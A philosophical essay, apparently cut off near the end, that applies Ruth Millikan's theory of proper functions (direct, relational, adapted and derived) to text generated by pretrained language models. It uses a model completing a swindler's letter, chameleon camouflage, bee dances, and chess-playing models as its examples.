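# Do a language model's outputs have functions? Millikan's derived proper functions applied to generated text

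## What it means to ask what a text is for

In one common sense, a thing's function is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, and can openers are for opening cans. The philosopher Ruth Millikan built a general theory of such functions in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and used it to explain how words and thoughts can be about things. The theory covers organs, animal signals, tools, customs and sentences. It also covers new products that resemble nothing made before, so it is a natural theory to try on the output of a language model, a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

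Suppose someone gives a language model the first half of a swindler's letter. The writer poses as a lawyer and tells a stranger that a distant relative has died and left money, and the text breaks off just as the writer brings up a fee. The model has only been pretrained, so it has learned to predict existing text but hasn't been trained to be helpful or to refuse. It completes the letter with the size of the fee, an account number, a deadline, and a request to tell nobody at the bank. The swindler's half is for cheating someone out of money. The model's half may be for that too, or for something else, such as fitting the text that comes before it, or it may be for nothing, like a cloud that is shaped like a face.

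The letter might fool someone if it were posted, but that wouldn't settle what it is for, because things can have effects that they are not for. Whether the model intends anything doesn't settle it either, since hearts intend nothing and still have a function. Philosophers have argued more over a different question, whether model outputs mean anything. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that they do, partly on the basis of Millikan's theory of language, while *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) allows them only an ersatz meaning that readers attribute to them. An answer to that question would leave the letter's purpose open, because a sentence with a clear meaning can be for warning, joking or fraud. Millikan worked out her definitions decades before these models existed, so applying them to a model's output is an inference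 from her theory.

### Function as a matter of history

Millikan calls what a thing is for its "proper function". This is an effect that explains, through history, why the thing or its maker exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The pumping of earlier hearts kept their owners alive long enough to have offspring, which helped spread the genes for hearts. The thumping didn't contribute to this, so pumping is a proper function of hearts and thumping is a side effect.

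Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, rests much of her case on things that fail. A diseased heart may be unable to pump at all, yet pumping is still what it is for; that is why a doctor calls it diseased. A theory that read functions off a thing's present abilities would have to say that such a heart has lost its function, or has it only by courtesy. Counting what usually happens does not help either. Most performances of a mating display may attract no mate, and the display is still for attracting one. (Most fraudulent letters presumably go into the bin.)

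Resemblance doesn't determine what a text is for either. In Millikan's examples, a piece of driftwood may look just like an oar without being one, and scratches that a glacier leaves on a rock may have the shape of the English word "green" without being an instance of the word. By the same reasoning, the model's half of the letter is not for swindling merely because it reads like a swindler's work.

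Millikan argues that defining a thing's function as what it would do under normal conditions still depends on history, because nobody can say which conditions are normal without looking at the past. A mouse will run from a cat, but not under water or after swallowing cyanide. Normal conditions can't simply be average ones. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but the remaining mouse would still escape cats in the same way. She argues that the relevant conditions are something like those in which fleeing helped earlier mice survive.

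The word "proper" has misled some readers. Millikan explains in *Biofunctions* that she meant it in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", and that a proper function sets a standard a thing can fail to meet, without implying that meeting it is good. Someone who says that a fraudulent letter's proper function is to mislead is not praising the letter.

### The part a thing plays in a system

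Scientists often use "function" in another sense, which the philosopher Robert Cummins set out to define in *Functional analysis* (1975). In this sense, a part's function is whatever it can do that helps explain a chosen capacity of the system it belongs to. The heart functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries oxygen. A worker's function on an assembly line is the task that helps explain how the line makes its product, whatever else the worker can do.

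Millikan regards these "Cummins functions" as legitimate but quite different from hers. Her example is rain. Clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle, and an account of how soil stays moist will mention them in that role. But clouds are not for making rain, so a cloud that drifts by without raining is not defective. On Cummins's definition, a thing must be capable of performing its function, and he expressly sets aside what designers or users intend. So a can opener too defective to open a can, however hard one forces it, lacks that function on his account but is still for opening cans on Millikan's.

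Millikan also had to be more careful about history because of the water cycle. Each stage of the cycle helps bring about the next, so rain helps, in a loose sense, to explain why there are more clouds later. Her fuller account in *Biofunctions* therefore requires a trait to have won out over actual competitors because of what it did. Some variants had the trait and others lacked it, and their different effects influenced which ones left copies. The water cycle doesn't meet this requirement because clouds have no such history.

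Cummins objected to the whole historical approach. He argued that an organ is present because of the genetic plan the organism inherits, and that plans change through mutation regardless of what the organ does. His example was the contractile vacuole, a tiny organ that freshwater protozoans use to expel excess water. Marine protozoans have it too, though they don't have excess water to expel. Millikan answers that a thing can have more than one cause. If expelling water kept some ancestors alive, it helps to explain why their descendants exist, and so why the descendants' vacuoles exist. That seems right about the lineage, but it doesn't address the marine case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reports that other defenders of historical functions have since dealt with organs that outlive their use by counting only recent selection.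 On that version, a penguin's flippers are not for flying, even if its ancestors used them to fly.

In Cummins's sense, the function of the model's letter depends on which system one chooses to explain. If a gang mails the letter to pensioners, it functions as bait in the gang's operation. If a researcher uses the same text to test a spam filter, it functions as a test item. If it sits unread on a disk, it may have no function at all. It is harder to say whether the text has a proper function, which it would keep even if no one read it.

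### Copies and products

Millikan's full definition takes up two chapters of the 1984 book. In the 1989 paper she gives a rough version, with two ways in which an item can have an effect F as a proper function:

- The item is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that actually did F, in part because of the very features that were passed on, and it exists because they did F.
- The item is the product of an earlier device that, in its circumstances, had F as a proper function, and that normally gets F done by making something like this item.

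*Millikan and Her Critics* (Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford, 2013) calls the functions of copies "direct" and those of products "derived". A heart has a direct proper function. When a chameleon sits on a brown branch, the brown of its skin has the derived proper function of hiding the animal. That function comes from the mechanism that colours the skin.

Copying here need not involve genes. The list in *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014) includes tools that people copy because earlier ones had certain effects, behaviour that an animal learns by trial and error, and the forms of a language. Fraudulent letters seem to belong on the list too, since swindlers reuse the dead relative and the urgent fee because letters with those features have brought in money. If they do belong, the form of the letter has a direct proper function of misleading people, whatever any one swindler intends.

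The definition is recursive. A product takes its function from a device that already has one, and that device's function needs a source too, and so on back to something that spread or survived because of its effects. Roloff infers in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that if a producer has no proper function, its products have no derived one. On this view, a language model's outputs can have derived proper functions only if the model itself has a proper function.

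### The accidental double

Millikan raises a difficult case for her own view that function depends on history. By a cosmic accident, scattered molecules come together and form a double of you, identical molecule for molecule. The double was not copied from anything, and nothing with a function made it. On Millikan's definition, its heart is therefore not for pumping blood, its eyes are not for seeing, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. On Cummins's account, however, its heart has every function that yours has.

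Many people take this as a reason to reject the theory. Millikan replies that her definition of "function" is theoretical, like the definition of water as H2O. It is meant to identify what lies behind the cases people ordinarily recognise, not to describe how they use the word. People who know what "gold" means can still mistake fool's gold for it, and they would likewise mistake the double's heart for something with a function. She adds that in the actual world nothing so intricate appears without the right history, so looking purposeful is as good a sign of purpose as red litmus paper is of acid, though still only a sign. She also argues that nothing about the double could count as a defect or a failure, because nothing in its past sets a standard it could fail to meet.

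The reply is stronger for hearts than for minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, Donald Davidson's "Swampman", and notes that people find it especially hard to accept that such a creature would have no beliefs or perceptions. Some philosophers have given up the historical requirement for this reason. Bence Nanay, for example, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. His proposal has also drawn heavy criticism.

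The requirement that a function come from the right sort of history is easier to accept for a letter, which raises no such worry about minds. If a faulty keyboard typed the second half of the swindler's letter by pure chance, it is not very strange to hold that the text is for nothing, however well it might work on a victim. A language model differs from the faulty keyboard because its output has a well-documented causal history, but it remains to be settled whether that history is of the right sort.

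### How a pretrained model comes to write

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

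Pretraining adjusts the model on a huge body of existing text, most of it from the web. At each position the model makes its forecast, and the training program looks up the token that actually comes next in the record. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Over a whole text the penalties add up:

loss = − Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it)

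With natural logarithms, a recorded token adds about 0.22 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.8, about 2.30 if the probability was 0.1, and nothing if it was 1. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 together add about 2.5, which is minus the logarithm of 0.08. (Jurafsky and Martin divide the total by the number of tokens, which affects only the scale.) The training program then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers, its weights, would affect the loss, and shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.

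During pretraining, the program discards each of the model's guesses and supplies the recorded text up to the next position. The model never has to continue from its own words, and nobody reads them. If the training text contains a swindler's letter, the loss depends on how much probability the model gave to the swindler's actual words, not on whether the victim paid.

When the model writes, there is no recorded next token to look up, so the program draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for another forecast. Operators can make the draw favor likely tokens more or less strongly with a setting called temperature. In the toy example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 the chance is 0.95. Unless the temperature is so low that the program always picks the most likely token,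 the same half-letter can get a different ending on each run. One run may produce the account number and the deadline, while another may close the quotation and continue with a police warning about such letters, since the web contains those warnings too.

### Where a function could come from

If the model's half of the letter has a proper function, that function may come from the model itself. Pretraining kept some settings of the weights and replaced others because of their effect on the loss. If this is the kind of history that gives a device a function, the text the model produces could have a function derived from the model's.

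The words are another candidate. "Fee" and "deadline" were in use long before language models, and on Millikan's account the forms of a language keep spreading only because they serve some stable function for speakers and hearers. A model that reproduces those forms might also reproduce their functions. Grindrod makes a similar argument about meaning.

A text's function may also come from the people who build the model, offer it to others and type things into it. Millikan holds that human purposes are themselves derived proper functions, and that things made in accordance with those purposes take functions from them. On this view, the function of the rest of the letter depends a good deal on who asked for it and why.

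A text could get functions from more than one of these sources, since Millikan thinks that most biological traits have several proper functions, and nothing in her definition limits a text to one. Possibly none of the sources gives the letter a function, though it could still cost someone all the money in their bank account.

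## How a new product can have a function

The model's half of the swindler's letter is almost certainly a new text. Its words and its trick are old, but the text as a whole isn't a copy of an earlier letter that brought in money, so the whole has no direct proper function. Animals also produce new things in this sense. A chameleon may show a pattern of blotches that no chameleon has shown before, and a bee may dance at a new angle. Millikan wanted her theory to cover such cases, and the second chapter of her 1984 book introduces three terms for them: relational, adapted and derived proper functions.

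### Producing a relation

A heart has the same job at every beat. An adding machine seems to do something different each time someone uses it. In the example that Millikan gives in *Biofunctions*, it returns 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next. But it always returns the sum of the numbers that went in, so under that description it does the same thing every time. (Millikan makes an exception for a machine that merely looks up each sum in a huge chart.)

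A thing has a relational proper function if its job is to produce something that stands in a specific relation to something else. Millikan's main example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than to produce any particular colour. It has this function because matching helped earlier chameleons escape predators, and so helped the mechanism spread. Roloff uses this camouflage story only as an illustration, and points to research suggesting that colour change may have evolved partly or wholly for signalling to other chameleons. Some tools also have relational functions. Unlike a hammer, which has the same job whatever the nail, a camera should produce a picture that depends on what is in front of the lens.

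Millikan credits the mechanism with producing a match, even though it makes only the skin colour and the branch was already there. Her reason is that nothing produces anything without using materials it didn't make. A carver who picks out a piece of wood and shapes it has produced a wooden spoon. She adds that other animals get the same match by moving to a spot that suits their colour, and that some probably alter the surroundings of their nests. In each case the animal produces a match by changing one side of the relation or the distance between the two.

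### From the relation to the occasion

Suppose the chameleon is now on a brown branch. The branch is what Millikan calls the adaptor, meaning the thing that the mechanism is responding to on this occasion. Given this adaptor, the mechanism has the job of turning the skin brown. That is an adapted proper function, which is what a relational function requires on one occasion. Likewise, when someone enters 59 and 79, the adding machine has the adapted function of returning 138. An adapted function lasts only as long as the circumstances do. Once the chameleon has climbed onto a green leaf, the mechanism no longer has the function of turning the skin brown, though its relational function is the same as before. (The word "adapted" has no connection here with "adaptation", the biologist's term for a trait that evolved because it was useful.)

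Adapted functions can be entirely new. Garson and Papineau (2019) point out in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that if the chameleon sits on something yellow, that exact shade may never have occurred anywhere its ancestors lived. Its color-changing mechanism still has the function of producing that shade.

The product is an adapted device, in this case the chameleon's brown skin colour. Millikan applies the term only to brown on a chameleon's skin that came about in the right way and in the right circumstances, not to brown in general, which also appears on shoes and in puddles.

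An adapted device can have a derived function. A chameleon's brown skin, for example, has the function of hiding the chameleon, even if no earlier chameleon was ever that shade of brown. According to Kingsbury's *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, the product takes over those functions of its maker that go beyond producing it.

Writers on Millikan don't always distinguish derived functions from adapted ones. The commentary *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes matching the current local background as a derived function of the colour-changing mechanism. Under Millikan's 1984 definitions, that would be an adapted function of the mechanism, and only the skin colour would have a derived one. The difference matters when deciding what a product is for, because a mechanism's function on a particular occasion is not automatically a function of its product.

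### The bee dance, step by step

The honeybee's dance involves a longer chain of functions. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances at an angle that corresponds by a fixed rule to the direction of the nectar. In the familiar case, the angle between the dance and straight up equals the angle between the nectar and the sun. Suppose the sun is due south and the nectar is to the southeast, 45 degrees to the left of the sun as seen from the hive. The bee dances 45 degrees to the left of straight up. The watching bees then fly southeast, find the nectar and carry some home.

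Roloff separates the functions of the mechanism inside the bee that produces the dance. Adding the angles from the example gives the following chain.

| The mechanism's function in general | What it requires this time | Does the dance have this function? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a dance whose angle corresponds to the direction of the nectar | Dance 45 degrees left of straight up | No, because this is the making of the dance |
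| Make other bees fly toward that nectar | Make them fly southeast | Yes, as a derived function specific to this occasion |
| Bring in nectar | Bring in nectar | Yes, as a derived function that is the same on every occasion |

The mechanism gets nectar into the hive by producing a dance that sends other bees to the nectar. The dance acquires the later steps, sending the bees and bringing in nectar, as its own functions. Sending bees southeast may be a new function, if no bee in this lineage ever found nectar in that direction, but bringing in nectar is as old as the dancing itself. The nectar is also involved in this process, but it gets no function from the mechanism, because the mechanism didn't make it.

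The bee's dance can send other bees to the nectar only if they are nearby and respond in the usual way. Millikan counts their presence among the historically normal conditions for the dance's success. If no other bee is watching, the dance achieves nothing, but its function is still to send bees to the nectar.

Millikan argues that a dance no bee has danced before can still have a function, even though it has no ancestors whose effects could explain why it exists. The dances of one kind of bee differ in their angles, but an untrained observer can hardly tell them apart. Whenever they have worked, the watching bees have flown in a direction that depended on the angle of the dance, always by the same rule. So the new dance shares a relational function with every earlier dance, which is to make other bees fly in the direction that corresponds to its angle. If the angle is 45 degrees to the left,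 that function requires them to fly southeast.

A dance therefore has two links to the past, one through the mechanism that made it and one through its form. These links normally give the dance the same function, but they can give it different ones. Suppose the nectar is to the southeast, but the bee mistakenly dances 45 degrees to the right, which corresponds to southwest. The dance is for sending bees southeast if we go by the mechanism and the nectar's actual position, but southwest if we go by its form. Millikan lets a thing have several proper functions, so we can accept both answers and say that the two functions conflict. Roloff lists conflicts between functions among the things that Millikan's terms can handle.

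### Three conditions

Roloff restates Millikan's definition as three conditions. Call the making of the item F1 and the further effect F2. The item has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

1. its maker has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
2. the maker performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. the maker produced the item in a way that at least approximates a Normal explanation of how it performs F1.

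A Normal explanation describes how things of a certain kind performed a function on the past occasions that led to their selection. The capital N shows that the word doesn't mean "average". For a new skin pattern, the explanation has to be a general account of how the mechanism produces patterns that match what the animal is sitting on. Kingsbury notes that it can't be about how earlier patterns of that type performed their function, since there may not have been any.

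The second condition, which Roloff calls serial, will decide most claims about derived functions. It requires the maker to achieve the further effect by way of the product. Millikan's rough definition from 1989 already includes this requirement, since the maker gets the effect "by means of producing" the item. Many things have several functions, none of which is a means to another. A duck's feathers keep it warm and trap air that keeps it afloat, and they can do either without the other. Blood carries oxygen, nutrients and hormones at the same time.

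A product doesn't inherit every function of the mechanism that produces it. Suppose chameleons change colour both to hide and to signal to rivals, as biological research suggests they may. When a chameleon alone on a branch turns brown to match it, the brown is for hiding. It isn't also for signalling, because turning brown here is not a step toward warning off a rival, even though the same mechanism produces signals on other occasions.

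The serial condition also means that a product's derived function includes only what the product is supposed to do once it has been made. The chameleon's mechanism has to match the branch when it produces the skin colour. The colour's own function is to then keep predators such as hawks from seeing the chameleon. If a maker had no function beyond producing its product, the product would have no derived function.

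Millikan's adding machine can illustrate this. In one version of the example, the adder is part of an animal, and natural selection has favoured it because the animal needs certain sums to forage well. The sums it produces therefore have the function of helping the animal find food. If a mechanism's only function were to produce correct sums, it should still produce 138 when given 59 and 79, and 139 would still be a mistake. But by Roloff's conditions, the 138 would have no derived function.

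### As general as the explanation allows

In *Biofunctions* Millikan adds a rule about how to describe functions, which she calls the descriptive generality requirement. In an example she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thicker skins. Thick skins would also protect them from cold, which these flies never encountered. Millikan agrees with Sober that the skins are for insulation, rather than only for keeping heat out, because they protect against heat and cold in the same way, by limiting the exchange of heat. To mention only hot weather would be like explaining a car crash by saying that the car left an asphalt road, when the asphalt had nothing to do with it.

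The rule prevents people from mistaking new circumstances for new functions. The canals in the inner ear help people stay upright in a gravitational field, and they serve the same function for an astronaut walking on the moon. A heart helps its owner wiggle her toes, but only because it supplies oxygen and nutrients to all her organs, whatever they are doing. A dog that fetches the newspaper is using its mouth for carrying, which is an old function of dogs' mouths. Given what this dog has learned, that function takes the form of carrying newspapers.

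Millikan also applies the rule to human skills. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had cited reading, writing and arithmetic as useful things that human brains do without having evolved to do them. Millikan suggests that these skills are more like turning brown or carrying newspapers. People acquire them through very general ways of learning, such as imitation, instruction and trial and error, which do have an evolutionary history.

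Under the rule, the proper function in the chameleon's case belongs to the match between the brown skin and the brown branch, and neither has a proper function by itself. Chameleons hid because their skin matched their background, whatever the color. A green chameleon on a green branch would be just as well hidden as a brown one on a brown branch.

This seems to contradict the claim that the brown skin is for hiding the chameleon. Millikan reconciles the two by treating talk of derived functions as a convenient way of describing relational ones. Saying that this brown skin is for hiding the chameleon describes what the skin must contribute on this branch for the whole arrangement to do what such arrangements have always done. The skin gets a share of the function and the branch doesn't, because the mechanism produced the skin to fit the branch, which was already there. Millikan writes that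 derived functions, which can look like new additions to the world, are "fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts".

If that is right, nobody can discover a product's derived function by studying the product alone. The evidence has to come from what the maker has a history of doing and from the circumstances in which it made the product. A claim that a product has some derived function can't be stronger than the claim that its maker has the corresponding relational function.

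### Products that come out wrong

A product can keep its function even when its maker makes a mistake. For example, a chameleon on a grey rock may produce a pattern of brown and green blotches, which will hide it only by luck. The pattern can still have its function under Roloff's third condition, because the way it came about only has to approximate a Normal explanation. That phrase comes from Millikan, who adds that the degree of approximation is undefined.

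Roloff defends this looseness on the grounds that the theory is supposed to explain why a malformed heart is still a heart and a false belief is still a belief. In Millikan's theory, beliefs are adapted devices that people's belief-forming mechanisms produce in response to the world. If something counted as a belief only when it came about exactly as the Normal explanation describes, there could be no false beliefs.

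Products can also succeed for the wrong reason. Kingsbury imagines a bright green chameleon on a brown log. A passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a patch of grass, where nothing can see it. The pigment mechanism has in a sense saved the animal from predators, but by failing completely to match the log. A Normal explanation doesn't have to cover this kind of luck.

Garson and Papineau offer a more difficult case. Animals learn by operant conditioning, in which rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. An unexpected reward triggers a release of dopamine in the brain, which seems to strengthen the connections between nerve cells that produced the behaviour. Alcohol, nicotine, cocaine and some other drugs cause a large release of dopamine even if the animal has gained nothing of biological value, so the connections grow stronger and the animal acquires a habit of seeking the drug.

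It is natural to say that the habit has the function of getting the drug. Garson and Papineau argue that this can't be a derived function. The conditioning system has the function of producing behaviour that has led to real rewards in the animal's experience, and the drug habit isn't behaviour of that sort. They conclude that the drug has set up a "rogue" selection process, which gives the habit its function independently of anything that evolution designed. (On their view a thing can get a function by outlasting its competitors, without copying.)

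Roloff replies that most of the process happens as it always has. Millikan distinguishes Normal explanations by how far back they reach. The shortest one begins with dopamine arriving at the connections and ends with the connections growing stronger, and the drug case fits it. A longer one also includes the dopamine's usual source, a reward, and here the drug case differs from the historical ones. Roloff thinks the fit is close enough for the strengthened connections, and the behaviour they produce, to have derived functions. The conditioning system isn't broken, just as a coffee machine isn't faulty because it has no coffee in it.

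The reply shows that a product can still have derived functions when its cause is unusual. It is less clear that the reply gives the habit the function Garson and Papineau had in mind. If the conditioning system produces habits in order to bring the animal things that are good for it, then the drug habit would seem to have that function too, and to be failing at it. Garson and Papineau say the habit's function is to get the drug, which it may do very well. They also say that the issue may not be worth disputing, since both approaches give a learned behaviour the same function in all the familiar cases.

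Nobody has said how much approximation is enough. There must be some limit, because a chameleon's skin is not an adapted device if somebody has painted it brown. The paint may hide the chameleon from hawks, but the pigment mechanism had no part in hiding it.

### Whether derived functions are an awkward addition

Garson also objected to derived functions in general, in a book from the same year as the paper with Papineau. In the passages that Roloff quotes, Garson concedes that Millikan's two kinds of function would together "do that job" of covering new products, but complains that the approach is inelegant. It first denies direct functions to anything that isn't a copy, then adds a second, lower-ranking kind of function to cover what it excluded. Garson thinks a good theory would have covered these things from the start.

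Roloff answers that Millikan didn't bring in anything extra. Some mechanisms survived because they produced a certain relation, and that is a fact about the mechanisms. If a mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, and the background is brown, that is enough to say that the mechanism should now turn the skin brown and that the brown skin should hide the animal. Garson's theory would need the same vocabulary. If things can get functions by outlasting their competitors, some will have done so by producing a relation, and someone will have to describe what they should do on a new occasion.

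Garson also worries about how far derived functions can extend. A bee can indicate a new place by varying a few features of its dance, such as its angle and speed, but no such variation will produce a dance about communism, which human beings can think about. Roloff accepts this point about bees but denies that it applies to derived functions in general. How new a product's function can be depends on how flexible its maker's relational function is. The bee's mechanism can respond only to the location of nectar, whereas people plausibly have mechanisms whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across. When someone first hears about democracy, such a mechanism has the adapted function of forming a concept of democracy, and the concept then has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies.

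Other critics think the theory lacks unity. Beth Preston argued in 1998 that a derived function can exist without the kind of selection that a direct function requires. Capraru takes up this argument in *Teleological functional explanations* and asks what makes the two the same kind of thing. A heart has its function because of a long history of selection, whereas a greenish pattern on a chameleon has its function because a mechanism produced it a moment ago.

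Capraru also argues that derived functions don't simply follow from direct ones. If they did, it would be contradictory to say that the chameleon's colour mechanism has the function of hiding it, that the mechanism has normally done this by producing matching patterns, and that the present pattern has no function. The last claim sounds odd, but Capraru sees no contradiction in it, and concludes that Millikan has two definitions where there should be one. Capraru proposes a single-clause definition, on which a thing's function is what the explanation of its origin makes normal for it to do, where doing this helps whatever produced it to reach the states it tends toward.

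In a 1999 reply to Preston that Roloff quotes, Millikan called her terms a "useful nomenclature" for something that direct functions already covered, since some direct functions are relational. Every proper function involves a history of selection, and a derived function relies on the maker's history. Roloff adds that no one should want hearts and new skin patterns to have exactly the same kind of function, because a heart comes from a line of hearts that selection favoured, while a new pattern isn't descended from earlier patterns.

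Capraru's test is less damaging than it looks. In the everyday sense of "function", a person can make all three statements without contradiction. But by Millikan's definition, saying that the present pattern is for hiding the chameleon just means that a mechanism with that history produced it as a step toward hiding the chameleon. A person who accepts that the pattern was produced this way but denies that it has a function is declining to use the word as Millikan defines it.

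Capraru anticipates another defence, which is to give the function to the whole match between skin and background, much as Millikan does. Capraru argues that this won't work for a pen, because a factory makes it and strangers use it years later on another continent, so it has no background to match. Roloff replies that a pen has the same job everywhere and so doesn't need a relational function. That covers ordinary pens, which are copies of earlier pens, but a completely new kind of writing tool would be a better test. Millikan traces the functions of such tools to human purposes, so she could presumably say that the tool has to fit what its inventor wanted, wherever anyone uses it.

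### Questions for any claimed derived function

A product doesn't have to be familiar or successful to have a derived function. Someone who claims that it has one, whether it is a skin pattern or a letter, should be able to answer these questions:

1. What produced it, and does that producer have a proper function? A producer without one has nothing to pass on.
2. Is producing such things part of the producer's job? Thumping isn't part of a heart's job, so a thump has no derived function.
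3. If the producer's job is to produce a relation, what is the relation, and what is the adaptor on this occasion? Without the adaptor, there is no saying what this particular product should be like.
4. Does the producer have any function beyond making the product? If its job ends there, the product can be correct or incorrect, but it isn't for anything.
5. Does the producer perform that further function by making things like this? A job that it does on other occasions, or in some other way, doesn't count.
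6. Is the description of the function as general as the explanation of past successes? Being brown never hid a chameleon except by matching something brown.
7. Did the product come about in roughly the way that such products did when they helped their producers to survive or spread? A badly matched skin passes, and a coat of paint doesn't.

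## First view: the model matches text as a chameleon matches its background

A pretrained model can be described as always producing text that fits the text it receives. This suggests a simple account of what the model's half of the swindler's letter is for. On this account, the model has the relational function of producing text that fits the prompt, which is the text someone gives it to continue. Each prompt determines what that function requires on one occasion, and the continuation is an adapted device, like the brown of a chameleon's skin. Millikan didn't propose this account, which combines her definitions with facts about pretraining. It also assumes that pretraining can give a model a relational function, which is a separate question.

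### Two ordinary prompts

Millikan's terms apply to both of the following examples. Suppose a prompt from a weather report reads "Tuesday: rain in the north, clearing by evening. Wednesday:", and the model adds "dry, with sunny spells". Or suppose the prompt is the start of a chess game, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3, in which each side has advanced a pawn and White has brought out a knight. The model adds Nc6, a common reply that brings out one of Black's knights.

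| | Chameleon | Weather report | Chess record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | The skin matches what the animal is sitting on | The new text fits the text before it | The new text fits the text before it |
| Adaptor | The brown branch | The report up to "Wednesday:" | The moves so far |
| Adapted function | Turn the skin brown | Supply a forecast for Wednesday in the same style | Supply a move that Black might well play here |
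| Product | The brown skin colour | "dry, with sunny spells" | Nc6 |

A continuation can fit the earlier text and still be false. On this view, the model has done its job even if a storm arrives on Wednesday. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people go on writing that it is Warsaw. "Warsaw" is then the wrong answer to a question about geography but still the right continuation of "the capital city of Poland is". Williams argues that a purely pretrained model's success depends on giving the right continuation, because pretraining isn't sensitive to whether a likely continuation is false.

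A prompt that nobody has written before gives the model a new adapted function, just as a branch of a new colour gives one to a chameleon's pigment mechanism. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models using only the characters in the records of 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. In a random sample of 100 games that the model played, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn. Yet 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal.

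A model that could only repeat stored games would fall under Millikan's exception for adding machines that look up their sums in a chart, because it would have no general way of fitting one text to another. Karvonen found evidence of a more general method. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell what stood on each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy. Karvonen then altered the larger model's activity so as to delete a piece, leaving the written record unchanged. After this, 92% of the model's next moves were legal on the altered board, compared with about 41% when Karvonen left the activity alone. (A model that recites a famous poem word for word may be closer to the chart.)

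### What the model is adapted to

The prompt is the obvious adaptor, but there are other candidates, because an adaptor may affect the mechanism only indirectly. A chameleon presumably registers a branch through the light it reflects, and the adaptor is still the branch. A model might likewise be adapted to something that affects it through the prompt.

| Candidate adaptor | Does it exist during training? | Does it exist during generation? |
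|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Yes, as the recorded text up to that point | Yes, though it soon includes the model's own words |
| The recorded next token | Yes, but the model makes its forecast without seeing it | No |
| The overall distribution of human text | Yes, though the model receives only a sample of it | Yes, but it affects the model only through the weights |
| The state of the writer who would have produced the prompt | Usually, at the time of writing | Sometimes, but there may be no such writer |

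During training, the recorded next token seems a natural choice for what the output has to match, since the loss depends on how much probability the model gave it. Millikan describes an imaginary sunflower, borrowed from B. C. Smith, that tracks the sun and keeps turning while the sun is behind a tree, so that it catches up with the sun on the other side. The flower has to match the sun even when it is hidden. Similarly, the next token in training is hidden from the model but already exists. When the model generates text, it has no recorded next token to match. The swindler's half-letter may have no other half, and if one exists, the program doesn't use it.

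The model can still have something to match when it writes, just as an adding machine can do its job without a copy of the answer. The machine's job is to produce the number that stands in a certain relation to 59 and 79, and an answer key would only be a way of checking the result. On this reading, the recorded tokens were the answer key during training, and the prompt is the adaptor. The distribution of human text determines what counts as fitting. It can't be the adaptor, because it is the same for the weather report and the chess game, so it can't by itself explain why "dry" fits one and a knight move fits the other.

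The comparison with addition has a weak point, because arithmetic determines the sum of two numbers that nobody has ever added, but human writing may not determine how a new text should continue. A prompt that has never occurred before has no recorded continuations to count. Appealing to what people would have written next conflicts with Millikan's distrust of such appeals in accounts of function. One might judge whether zigzagging helps a squirrel flee danger by asking how it would fare if it didn't zigzag, but she replies that there is no fact about what it would do instead. A defender of the matching view would do better to define fit by the regularities in texts that people actually wrote, since those regularities made earlier forecasts succeed. They determine a good deal about how a weather report should continue, but perhaps very little about how to continue a prompt of random letters.

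The writer is the remaining candidate for the background. If the prompt stands to the writer as light stands to the branch, then the model's function is to continue as that writer would, given what the writer knows, wants and is good at. This would explain the swindler's letter, since someone who has written the first half wants money and will soon have to ask for it. However, the person who typed the prompt may be a researcher who made the letter up, so there may be no swindler for the model to match. A chameleon still has a branch to match, even if a coloured lamp makes it get the colour wrong.

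### Whether models track the writer

The idea that language models imitate the people behind a text predates most experiments on it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) credit it to several earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In their own version, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training mainly refines one of them, the helpful assistant. In one of their examples, a pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. They argue that completing the story requires a model of what Linda and David believe and want, and also of the story's implied author. If so, a single prompt can involve several minds, which makes "the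 state of the writer" a less definite adaptor for the model than a branch is for a chameleon.

Berger and Dung, in *Mask or Mind?*, distinguish several such accounts. On Shanahan's simulator view, a model plays a range of possible characters at once, and the range narrows as the text grows. Berger and Dung read the 2023 version of this view as a way of describing behaviour, with next-token prediction as the only underlying mechanism. The persona view of Marks and colleagues adds the claim that the model represents the characters internally and that these representations shape what it writes. Experimenters can test that claim by looking for features of the writer in a model's internal activity and then changing them.

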